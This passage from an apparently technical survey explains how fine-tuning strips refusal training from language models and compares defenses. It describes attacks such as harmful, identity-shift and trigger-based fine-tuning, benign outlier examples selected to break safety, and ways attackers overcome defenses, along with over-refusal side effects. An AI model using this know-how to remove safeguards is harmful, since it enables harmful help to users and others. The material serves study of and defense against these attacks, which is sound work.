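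The researchers also measured where in an answer refusal training had changed the models' predictions. At each position $k$ of a harmful answer $y$, they calculated the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

$$D_k = \sum_{w} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(w \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(w \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ that could come next. $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ gives the probabilities under the model with refusal training, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives them under the version without it. If the two versions assign the same probabilities, $D_k$ is zero. For both Llama and Gemma, $D_k$ was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

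Harmful fine-tuning also acts most strongly at the start of an answer. A chat model gives a compliant opening to a harmful request a very low probability, so the loss there is large and produces large updates. Qi, Panda and colleagues tracked Llama 2 as it trained on 100 harmful examples and found the largest losses and the largest changes at the start of the answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

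In a further test, the researchers changed the loss to keep the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens close to their original values, while letting those of later tokens change much more. After training on the 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent under ordinary training. For Gemma, the rates were 1.9 and 81.6 percent. This is the best evidence that the attack works by changing the first few tokens of the answer, because the test altered that suspected cause instead of only measuring it.

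Refusal training mainly affects the opening of a response, even though its examples contain complete refusals. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the rest of a refusal is fairly predictable after an apology, even for a model without refusal training. Predictable tokens add little to the loss, so training hardly changes the model's behavior after the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove this for an idealized case in which the later tokens are almost certain. In the two Llama models they measured, those tokens had probabilities of only about 0.5, so the proof describes a tendency rather than a strict rule.

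The pattern also appears in models newer than those of 2023. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found it in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 early in the answer to about 0.5 later. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes shallow refusal training as a known property of current models. But the pattern isn't inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained them to reason about safety, and both methods changed the models' predictions well past the opening of the answer.

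### What the first words don't explain

Deeper refusal training helps but does not fully solve the problem, which suggests that shallowness is only part of the cause. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama 2 to return to a refusal even after starting a harmful answer. The new model resisted several prompt-based attacks much better. Harmful fine-tuning still broke it, though often with a lower success rate. Part of the reason may be that harmful demonstrations contain complete answers, so they also train the model to comply at later points where it would otherwise refuse.

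Yang and colleagues' results in Chinese and French are also hard to explain by first words alone. An answer in Chinese begins with different tokens from an answer in English, so raising the probability of a few English openings shouldn't affect it much. The hidden trigger is similarly hard to explain, because that model's answers began in one of two ways depending on what was in the request. Fine-tuning seems to change whatever determines whether the model complies, and the first words reflect that change. Zhan and colleagues suggest something like this when they describe a general "affirmativeness" that fine-tuning brings out.

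More direct evidence of a deeper change is still limited. *GradShield* (2026) describes a test that gave every harmful training answer the same new opening. The attack success rate still rose from 4 to 100 percent, and the model's internal tendency to comply grew stronger. But the new opening was itself a promise to help, so the test only rules out an explanation that depends on one particular first word.

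A model that refuses weakly may still recognize harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness in a model's activations, read at specially inserted tokens, became clearer as a harmful answer went on. The model apparently has information that could stop the answer but doesn't use it. Lyu and colleagues also found that a model can switch from refusing to complying long after a safe opening, so protecting the first few words can't be a complete defense.

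### Open models and clever prompts

Someone who wants harmful help could download an open model and remove its refusals at home, as Yang and colleagues did in an hour, or use an uncensored version that someone else has published. Zhan and colleagues used one, based on Llama 2, to write the training answers for their attack on GPT-4. That model could already help with requests like those, so fine-tuning GPT-4 to answer them added little danger.

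Attacking a closed model adds danger when the model can do something harmful that open models can't. The capability gap was large in 2023. After the attacks, GPT-4 scored 81.3 percent on MMLU and the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 54.5 percent. Zhan and colleagues also tried 16 harder requests, including one about weapons that they said open models struggled with. The fine-tuned GPT-4 helped with 10 immediately and with the other 6 after further conversation, while the original model kept refusing those 6. This suggests that fine-tuning produced harmful help that prompting didn't, but 16 requests are too few to show how often that happens. The case for added danger is weaker for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had a smaller lead over the largest Llama 2 model.

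A prompt can get around refusals without any training, but less reliably. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, prompts found by automated search succeeded on 36.5 percent of the 330 harmful requests, while fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples succeeded on 88.9 percent. The effects of fine-tuning also last, so an attacker can give other people access to the altered model without teaching them special prompts.

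These rates don't measure how much damage the answers could do. The tests mixed requests for malware with requests for financial advice, and two of the four prompts that the original GPT-4 answered concerned gambling and taxes. Qi, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess how realistic or serious the harms were. Judging the added danger would require comparing the altered closed model with the best available open model on the same dangerous task, and repeating the comparison as both improve.

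The provider of a closed model also keeps some control and can shut down an altered version, whereas Meta can't recall copies of Llama 2 that people have downloaded. But Qi, Zeng and colleagues argue that if the provider doesn't use that control, a fine-tuning service brings the risks of a closed model closer to those of an open one.

Failed refusals can harm a product's users even if the same harmful answers are available from open models. Qi, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren and assumes that the original safeguards still work. If they don't, the children may receive harmful answers from a product their school trusts.

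## Keeping refusals intact during fine-tuning, 2023 to 2026

A provider that runs the fine-tuning can influence what a customer's examples do to the model by adding examples of its own, limiting how far the weights move, leaving out damaging examples, or training the model once more at the end. Researchers have tried all of these methods since 2023, and some have tried to make models more resistant to harmful examples before fine-tuning. Many of the defenses look strong in the tests their designers chose but weaker in tests by other teams. Researchers have seldom tested them against an attacker who knows about the defense, or against an attack with as few as ten harmful examples.

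### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest defense adds harmful requests with safe answers to the training data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three base models with no refusal training. After training on 20,000 ordinary instructions, one model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 harmful instructions. The researchers then added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe answers, which were mostly refusals, and the researchers checked them by hand. Even 100 examples made the models' answers somewhat less harmful, and a few hundred, about 3 percent of the data, made them much less harmful. Scores on standard tests hardly changed. Accuracy on a reading test was 77.2 percent without safety examples and 77.1 percent with 2,000.

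When Bianchi and colleagues asked 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds, the model with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half. The standard tests had missed this side effect. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few harmless questions of this kind. Safety examples phrased as questions gave less protection against harmful commands than examples phrased as commands.

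This experiment had no attacker and no harmful training data. *GradShield* describes a harder test, in which researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Adding 100 safety examples lowered the attack success rate only from 98 to 93 percent. The researchers also tried 100 identity-shift examples, which contain only harmless requests but teach the model to play an agent that obeys every instruction. With these, the same defense lowered the rate from 75 to 8 percent.

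The loss formula may explain the difference. Answers the model considers unlikely change its weights most, so safety examples have little effect at first because they show what the model already does. Once the harmful examples have weakened the model's refusals, the safety examples begin to counteract them, and the two have opposing effects for the rest of training. Identity-shift data contains no answers to harmful requests, so nothing in it directly contradicts the added refusals.

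It is also unclear how many safety examples a customer with a small file of 20 letters would need, because neither experiment covered a file that small. Three percent would be less than one example, while 100 safety examples would outnumber the letters five to one.

BackdoorAlign, a 2024 variant, uses a secret text as a backdoor that triggers refusals of harmful requests. The provider puts this text in front of a few safety examples during training, and then in front of every request to the finished model. With 11 safety examples, this lowered the attack success rate from 98 to 84 percent in the test with harmful examples and from 75 to 11 percent in the identity-shift test. It can also make the model less useful. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 to write database queries and found that BackdoorAlign lowered its score on that task from 99.4 to 91.5.

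### Safety data from the model itself

Ideally, a provider would mix in the data that originally taught the model to refuse, but developers rarely publish that data, even for open models. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, have the model generate a substitute:

1. The model writes requests on safety-related subjects and then answers them.
2. Software removes duplicates, requests that are off the subject, and requests that look trivial or garbled.
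3. A second model looks for unsafe answers, which the researchers replace with safe ones.
4. The software mixes the resulting examples with the customer's data.

The training then minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim C_f}\big[-\log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat{C}}\big[-\log P_{\theta'}(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{r}{1-r}$$

$C_f$ is the customer's data, $\hat{C}$ is the generated safety data, $\theta'$ is the model weights being trained, and $r$ is the share of safety data. When $r$ is 10 percent, the safety loss has a weight of about 0.11.

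Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless tasks, such as math problems and medical questions. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers to harmful test requests after this training. BeaverTails is a public safety dataset.

| Model | No safety data | 10% generated data | 10% BeaverTails data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95% | 0.50% | 14.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28% | 0.58% | 31.60% |
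| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41% | 10.70% | 42.21% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54% | 13.68% | 43.42% |

For three of the four models, mixing in the public safety data gave much worse results than using no safety data, which the researchers attribute to poor-quality examples. A provider therefore can't assume that a dataset labeled as safety data will make a model safer. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four whose developer released the original safety data, and mixing that in gave 0.60 percent, about the same as the generated data.

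Most of the benefit for Llama 3 came from the corrected answers. The rate was 0.58 percent when the researchers corrected the unsafe answers and 4.99 percent when they discarded them. This fits the explanation above, since the model wouldn't have given the corrected answers by itself.

More safety data wasn't always better. When the share of generated safety data rose from 10 to 30 percent during math training, Llama 3's rate of unsafe answers on one difficult test set rose from 0.86 to 8.07 percent. Adding safety data usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, but Mistral lost 9 points on a test of pronouns and 4 on medical questions. The experiments measured accidental damage from ordinary datasets, at least one of which has thousands of examples. They included no harmful training data and therefore no attacker.

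### Keeping the model close to the original

Another approach leaves the data alone and penalizes the model for departing from its original behavior. In its general form, the training minimizes

$$L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's examples, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model with its refusal training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. A penalty strong enough to preserve every refusal may also block the changes the customer wants.

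Qi, Panda and colleagues therefore concentrated the penalty on the first five tokens of an answer, where refusal training does most of its work. The loss for an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Every position $t$ has its own $\beta_t$, which is large at the start of the answer and small later on. The effect is easiest to see in the gradient. It is the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by

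$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

At the beginning of training the two models are identical, so $w_t$ is 1 and the example has its full effect. As the token becomes more probable than it was under the original model, $w_t$ shrinks. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second through fifth tokens. When one of those tokens becomes ten times as probable, $w_t$ falls to about 0.02 and the token has almost no further effect on training. For later tokens they set $\beta_t$ to 0.1, so the same tenfold increase only lowers $w_t$ to 0.89.

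This is the loss that preserved most refusals after training on 100 harmful examples. The researchers tried other training data too, with these rates of harmful answers:

| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary loss | Llama 2, protected opening | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-shift examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 harmful examples with a trigger and 100 refusals without it, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
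| Harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The method's effect on usefulness varied by model and task. Llama 2's accuracy after training on math problems was 37.4 percent with the protected opening and 41.7 percent without it. Its scores for dialogue summaries and database queries fell by less than 2 points, and Gemma's scores barely fell on any of the three tasks. Qi, Panda and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the method might get around it, but they didn't test such an attack.

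*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes choosing which tokens to protect by their identity rather than their position. The method compares a model's answers to harmful questions with those of its base version and finds the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most. It then limits changes to those tokens during fine-tuning.

A blunter limit is to freeze some of the weights so that no example can change them. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports attacks on six open models with 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 harmful examples, three times each, and is one of the few projects to test as few as ten. Freezing helped when harmful examples had slipped into a customer's ordinary data by accident, but it didn't defend against an attacker who can decide what share of the file is harmful.

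### Projecting the adapter

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets the fine-tuning run normally and alters the adapter afterward. It needs two versions of the model, one with refusal training and one without. For each weight matrix, the difference between them is $V$, the change that refusal training made. The method then replaces the adapter's update $\Delta W$ with

$$\Delta W_{\text{new}} = C\,\Delta W, \qquad C = \frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V \rVert_F}, \qquad V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{unaligned}}$$

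Here $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the overall size of $V$. Multiplying the update by $C$ favors the parts that run along the main directions of $V$ and weakens the rest. The method does this only in layers where the projected update would differ a lot from the original, so that the adapter keeps most of what it has learned.

Safe LoRA gave little protection in the experiments for *GradShield*. With its default settings, the attack success rate after training on 100 harmful examples among 1,100 was 99 percent, compared with 98 percent without a defense. With identity-shift data, it was 62 percent, down from 75. The summaries were about as good as without the defense. A possible reason for the weak protection is that a projection keeps movement in both directions along a line, so an update that reverses refusal training lies along the same directions as $V$ and can pass through. Other settings might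 have worked better, and the attacker in this test did not try to exploit the method.

### Preparing a model before release

None of these defenses helps when the attacker runs the training, as anyone can with an open model. Preparation before release is an attempt to deal with that case, and a provider could also use it for a fine-tuning service. Vaccine, from 2024, assumes that harmful fine-tuning will disturb the model's activations, so it disturbs them in advance:

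$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert \le \rho}\; L_{\text{safe}}(\theta, \epsilon)$$

At each step of refusal training, the software looks for the disturbance $\epsilon$, no larger than $\rho$, that most damages the model's safe answers, then updates the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives those answers anyway. Booster, from the same year, simulates a small step of harmful training. If that step would make harmful answers much more probable, a penalty pushes the weights toward values where the same step would raise that probability less. This is intended to slow a real attack.

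Such a model can look safe at release. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026), models prepared with Vaccine or Booster refused every harmful test prompt before the attack. After fine-tuning on poisoned data, the Vaccine model refused 30 percent and the Booster model 50 percent. That gap may be chance variation, since a combination of the two methods kept 20 percent of its refusals in one run and 40 percent in another with the same settings.

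An attacker may not need to know how a developer prepared a model, because a higher learning rate can be enough to overcome the preparation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning at a low learning rate succeeded 16.5 percent of the time against Vaccine and 0.4 percent against Booster, but at a higher rate it succeeded 78.7 and 62.7 percent of the time. When harmless training came before harmful training, the success rates were 75.5 percent against Vaccine and 63.5 percent against Booster, both higher than the 44.5 percent for a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. The paper's own method, which prepares the model against stronger simulated attacks, held the success rate to 30.8 percent.

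Preparation can also damage useful abilities. After one of the milder attacks in the same paper, the Booster model solved 8 percent of a set of math problems, while the model without preparation solved 16 percent and the Vaccine model 29 percent. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Vaccine did almost no damage but also helped very little. After harmless training on database queries, 14.6 percent of attacks succeeded with Vaccine and 15.4 percent without it.

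In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested preparation more systematically. They attacked four methods, mostly for image models, changing one feature of the attack at a time: the harmful data, the training method, or the model's starting weights. Each kind of change weakened the protection substantially, and in many cases the prepared model relearned the harmful ability nearly as well as an unprepared one. An attacker with a copy of the weights can keep trying variations until one works. It remains unclear how well these methods would withstand an attack with only ten harmful examples, but the results give little reason to rely on them against a determined attacker.

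### Filtering examples by their gradients

A provider that controls the training can estimate the harm an example would do before using it. *GradShield* (May 2026) gives every example a score:

$$h(x) = g\big(\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0, x)\big) \cdot \nabla_\theta S(\theta_0)$$

$\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, and $g$ turns the gradient of the loss into the update the training software would make. $S$ measures how safely the model responds to one harmful test request. It is the model's score for a word that typically opens a refusal, minus its score for a word that typically opens a compliant answer. Training moves the weights opposite to $g$, so a high $h(x)$ means that learning from example $x$ would make a refusal less likely. For small steps, $h(x)$ approximates how much safer the model would be if trained without the example than with it. Measuring this directly would take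 a separate training run for every example.

The provider would use the score as follows:

1. It fine-tunes the model on the whole file and tests the result. If the model passes, there is nothing more to do.
2. If the model fails, the software scores all the examples and removes those with unusually high scores.
3. It trains the original model again on the remaining examples, and tests both safety and usefulness.
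4. If either test fails, it moves the cutoff and tries again. After a set number of attempts, it rejects the job.

Scoring takes about as long as one pass through the data, so it adds about a quarter to the time of a four-pass training run. The second training run adds more time, but only files that fail the first test need it.

Filtering lowered the attack success rate from 98 to 1 percent when 100 of 1,100 examples were harmful, and from 75 to 1 percent with identity-shift examples. The quality of the summaries did not suffer, but accuracy on two sets of science questions was 2 to 3 points lower than without a defense. Filtering was less effective when most of the file was harmful. With 900 harmful examples out of 1,000, a quarter of attacks still succeeded after two rounds.

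The researchers also tried one attack tailored to the defense. Since $S$ depends on the first word of an answer, they made every harmful answer open with the word that normally begins a refusal. The attack success rate after filtering was 7 percent, so $S$ must depend on more than the opening word. But they excluded backdoors and data written in code, both of which could let a harmful model pass the safety test in the first step.

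They didn't run the ten-example attack either. If all ten examples are harmful, the filter has no ordinary examples to compare them with or to keep, so the provider would have to rely on the safety test and reject the job. A single harmful example among 20 letters should be easier to notice, provided it does enough damage to make the model fail the first test.

### Repairing a model with one example

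The provider can also repair a model's refusals after fine-tuning has damaged them. Some methods prune the weights that seem responsible or reset part of the model to its original values. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that further training on a single safety example could restore a model's refusals. They fine-tuned three open models on harmful examples, then trained each for ten passes on one general harmful request paired with a short refusal. They measured attack success rates on 330 harmful requests.

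| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After repair | After 1,000 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | 100.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | 100.0% | 10.6% |

The results after 500 harmful examples were similar. GPT-4.1 also went from 96.4 percent back to 0, although OpenAI's service required at least ten examples for the repair. Only one experiment used ten harmful examples. It tested how quickly the repair takes hold in Llama 2, and the repair settled within ten passes whether the model had learned from 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples.

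To find a good repair example, the researchers searched 256 candidates for the one that best satisfied two aims:

$$\min_{s}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_s\big) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{task}}} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, \pi_s\big)$$

This is slightly simplified. $\pi_s$ is the model after repair with candidate $s$, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\pi_{\text{tuned}}$ is the model after the customer's fine-tuning. The repaired model should respond to harmful requests as the original does and perform the customer's task as the fine-tuned model does. Results on Llama 2 depended on the example used. Refusals of vague, general requests left success rates of 0 to 0.3 percent, while a refusal about malware left 16.4 percent.

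Surprisingly, one example is enough to repair the model, even though 100 safety examples mixed into the training data did little. The researchers attribute this to all refusals pushing the weights in much the same direction. In the gradient of one safety example, 20 directions out of thousands accounted for 86 to 95 percent of the squared size, and they overlapped heavily with the average gradient of all 256 candidates. Timing probably matters too. In mixed data, the harmful examples counteract the safety examples until training stops, whereas the repair includes no harmful examples. Once the model has learned to comply, it also gives the refusal a low probability, so training on the refusal produces large updates.

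The repair held up against several more complicated attacks. In one, a trigger activated the harmful behavior. The repair lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 with the trigger from 92.7 percent to 0, even though the repair example did not contain the trigger. In another, the attacker knew the repair question and trained the model to answer it harmfully, but the repair worked just as well. Mistral did worst when the harmful training answers ended with misleading text, but the repair still lowered the attack's success rate from 100 to 22.8 percent, slightly below the rate before the harmful training. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt more thoroughly, which they left to future work.

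Repair took one or two minutes of computing time and lowered scores on the customer's task by at most 0.3 points. Using more repair examples lowered those scores noticeably without making the models much safer. The usefulness tests covered database queries, math, summaries, general knowledge and conversation, none of which is designed to detect over-refusal. This is a possible concern because all three models in the table refused more after the repair than they had originally, and a sample answer from the repaired Llama closely followed the wording of the repair example. A test like Bianchi and colleagues', with harmless questions that only sound dangerous, would show whether repeating a single refusal ten times also causes over-refusal.

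The repair also has to be the last training step, so it can protect a provider's service but not a model that people can download and train again. And it restores only refusals. If a stranger's letter in the training data has taught a model to praise a particular bank, training it on an example of declining a harmful request does not teach it to stop.

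## Harmless data and single examples that weaken refusals, 2024 to 2026

A provider can search a training file for harmful answers, but harmless data can weaken refusals too. Qi, Zeng and colleagues noticed this in 2023, though the effect looked small compared with that of ten harmful examples. Later work found that the effect could be large, and that someone could increase it by choosing which harmless examples to use. By 2026, researchers had undone much of a model's refusal training with ten harmless preference pairs, and in other experiments with a single pair or a single prompt.

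### Refusals lost by accident

The broadest test of ordinary data appeared in November 2026. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained eight chat models of 8 to 32 billion weights on five public datasets, using 1,600 examples at a time. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general or programming requests with helpful answers, GSM8K contains school math problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. The researchers counted refusals as weakened if a model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

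For seven of the models, the researchers trained 21 adapters on each dataset. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. The math problems weakened them in three cases, all on the same model, and the medical questions never did. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests before training. Adapters trained on the three general collections raised that to between 34 and 59 percent, and training all the weights instead raised it to between 54 and 84 percent.

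Chance affected these results too, with runs that differed only in their random seed ending up as much as 26 points apart. Providers also can't assume that math problems are always safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on the math problems in GSM8K substantially weakened refusals in Llama 3.1 8B, while Cao and colleagues found almost no weakening in the same model. The two teams trained and tested their models differently, which may fully explain the conflicting results.

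Fraser and colleagues tested whether the content of the data weakens a model's safety or whether any further training would. They took the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, had a small Llama model answer them, and trained the model on its own answers. It lost far less of its safety than it did when trained on the original answers. That fits the loss formula, since training changes a model little when it already assigns the answers a high probability.

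Fraser and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on both datasets through OpenAI's service, and the model complied with fewer harmful requests afterward. They suspect that OpenAI added safeguards during or after training, which would make it impossible to tell what effect the data had on its own.

### A hundred outliers

If ordinary datasets weaken refusals, some of their examples probably do more damage than others. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked for the worst ones with a standard method for finding outliers in a dataset. It starts from an estimate of how much one training step on example $z$ would lower the loss on another example $z'$:

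$$L(z';\theta) - L(z';\theta_{\text{new}}) \approx \eta\,\nabla L(z';\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta)$$

$\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\theta$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ are the weights before and after the step. If $z'$ and $z$ are the same example, the right-hand side is $\eta$ times the squared length of that example's gradient. A high value means that a step on the example moves the weights unusually far, often because its answer is unlike anything the model would have written.

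Guan and colleagues removed openly harmful examples from Alpaca and Dolly, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranking examples from one of the two datasets. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
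| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The untrained model scored 1.18 and a model trained on purely harmful examples scored 3.55, so the harmless outliers did about as much damage as openly harmful data. He, Xia and Henderson published an earlier method in 2024 that achieved similar scores, but it needed a set of harmful examples and a set of safe ones for comparison.

More than 90 percent of the examples selected by the first version of the ranking had very short answers, some only a word long. Guan and colleagues explain this with the finding that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Training on a very short answer changes only the model's predictions of those words. The resulting model complied with harmful requests but answered in a word or two, which limited the harm it could do. The researchers therefore adjusted the ranking to favor longer answers, and the table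 shows the results of that version.

The altered models' score on a general test of conversation fell from 5.40 to 3.85 with the Alpaca outliers and to 3.48 with the Dolly outliers. Random examples lowered it even further. Training on such a small, miscellaneous file seems to reduce a model's skills whether or not anyone chose the examples to do harm.

Two further experiments by Guan and colleagues come closer to a planted-data attack. In the first, they mixed roughly 20 outliers into ordinary Dolly data, making up 1 percent of about 2,000 examples. The model became significantly more harmful than one trained on random examples alone, especially when each update used only a few examples. In the second, they trained a model on 100 outliers and then on 2,000 ordinary examples, and much of the harmfulness remained.

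An attacker can rank the examples without access to the target model. Outliers chosen with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 also weakened refusals in the 70-billion-parameter version and in four models of other types. All of these models were open, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same outliers would work on a closed one.

### Two explanations and their predictions

In autumn 2026, two teams offered different accounts of how harmless data can weaken refusals. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, emphasize how the model would have responded before training. A cautious model refuses some harmless requests because they sound dangerous. If the training data pairs such a request with a helpful answer, training teaches the model to answer a request it would have refused. Fine-tuning on harmful data teaches the same change for harmful requests, and what the model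 learns from one kind of request may carry over to the other.

The team tested this by inserting alarming words into harmless requests and leaving the helpful answers alone. When several such words were scattered through each request, Llama 3.1 8B refused 91 percent of the requests before training. After training on them and their answers, it failed to refuse 69 percent of a separate set of harmful requests. When the same words stood together at the end of each request, the model refused 94 percent before training, but afterward it still refused all but 5 percent of the harmful requests. Wang and colleagues think the model learned to ignore alarming words in that position. It could not do this with scattered words, so it became less inclined to refuse in general. A single scattered word had little effect because the model seldom refused those requests before training.

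They then reworded 100 ordinary requests in four ways that were increasingly likely to make the model refuse, and kept the answers the same. Before training, the model refused 6, 18, 49 and 88 percent of the requests in the four versions. After training, the harmfulness scores on a scale of 1 to 5 were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, compared with 1.00 for the original wording. This is a neat result because only the wording of the requests differed. But each score comes from a single run, and the effect was modest compared with the 4.64 that openly harmful data produced in another experiment.

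Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, consider the choice of data less important. In their account, a model first recognizes that a request is harmful, and its late layers then turn that recognition into a refusal. They call this second step routing and think almost any fine-tuning can disturb it. When they fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random Alpaca examples, harmful compliance rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. They also tried first training the model on 10,000 additional safety examples, which reduced harmful compliance to zero. Fine-tuning on the same 100 harmless examples still raised it to 59.6 percent.

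The damage was easy to reverse. Training on ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to zero, similar to the single-example repair that Zhang and colleagues reported. In the model with the additional safety training, starting each answer with an apology lowered the rate from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without any further training. An apology contains no information about which requests are dangerous, so the model must still have been able to recognize them.

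The evidence that the problem lies in the last layers is weaker. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights, using a matrix called the empirical Fisher:

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to harmful request $i$, and $N$ is the number of requests. The largest eigenvalue of $F$ gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. After training on harmless data, it grew 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while the same measurement for science questions grew 1.2-fold. But a refusal's gradient tends to grow simply because the refusal has become unlikely, so the growth could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

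The researchers also copied the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for refusing. Copying them would probably have had this effect wherever the damage was, because the model computes its next token directly from those activations.

For each original model, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, or probes, to tell harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations. They applied these probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 percent of the original separation, and the others kept 87 percent.

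This supports Guo's view that the model still detects harm but acts on it less. It doesn't support the emphasis on the last layers, because in five of the eight models the change was visible halfway through the network. A probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

The two accounts differ most clearly on random harmless data. Wang and colleagues' explanation implies that training on requests the model already answers should do little damage. Their own runs with ordinary Alpaca data support this, as do Guan's 100 random examples. According to Guo and colleagues, such data can do a lot of damage if the training moves the weights far enough, and their 75.4 percent is hard to explain otherwise. Their training evidently changed the model substantially, because its MMLU score also fell from 68.6 to 55.0 percent.

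They also disagree about whether choosing the data carefully would help. Guo and colleagues reversed Guan's ranking and trained on the 100 Alpaca examples it rated least dangerous. Harmful compliance still reached 66.7 percent, compared with 76.2 percent for random examples. The supposedly safe examples did less damage than random ones to one version of the model with additional safety training, and more damage to another.

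On Guo's account, adapters should protect refusals because they restrict how the weights can change. They did so with 100 examples, when harmful compliance in Llama 3.1 8B was only 2.4 percent, but compliance reached 44.8 percent with 5,000. Cao and colleagues saw similar losses with adapters after 1,600 examples, so the protection weakens fairly soon as the number of examples grows.

Neither account explains why training on general requests weakens refusals so much more than training on math problems does. Models rarely refuse the requests in Alpaca, which is a problem for Wang and colleagues' account. Guo and colleagues' account has trouble with the math result, because training on math problems also changes the weights. Both accounts may still be partly right. Heavy training on almost anything could damage refusals as a side effect, and much lighter training could do so if every example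 directly trains the model not to refuse.

### Training a model to refuse less

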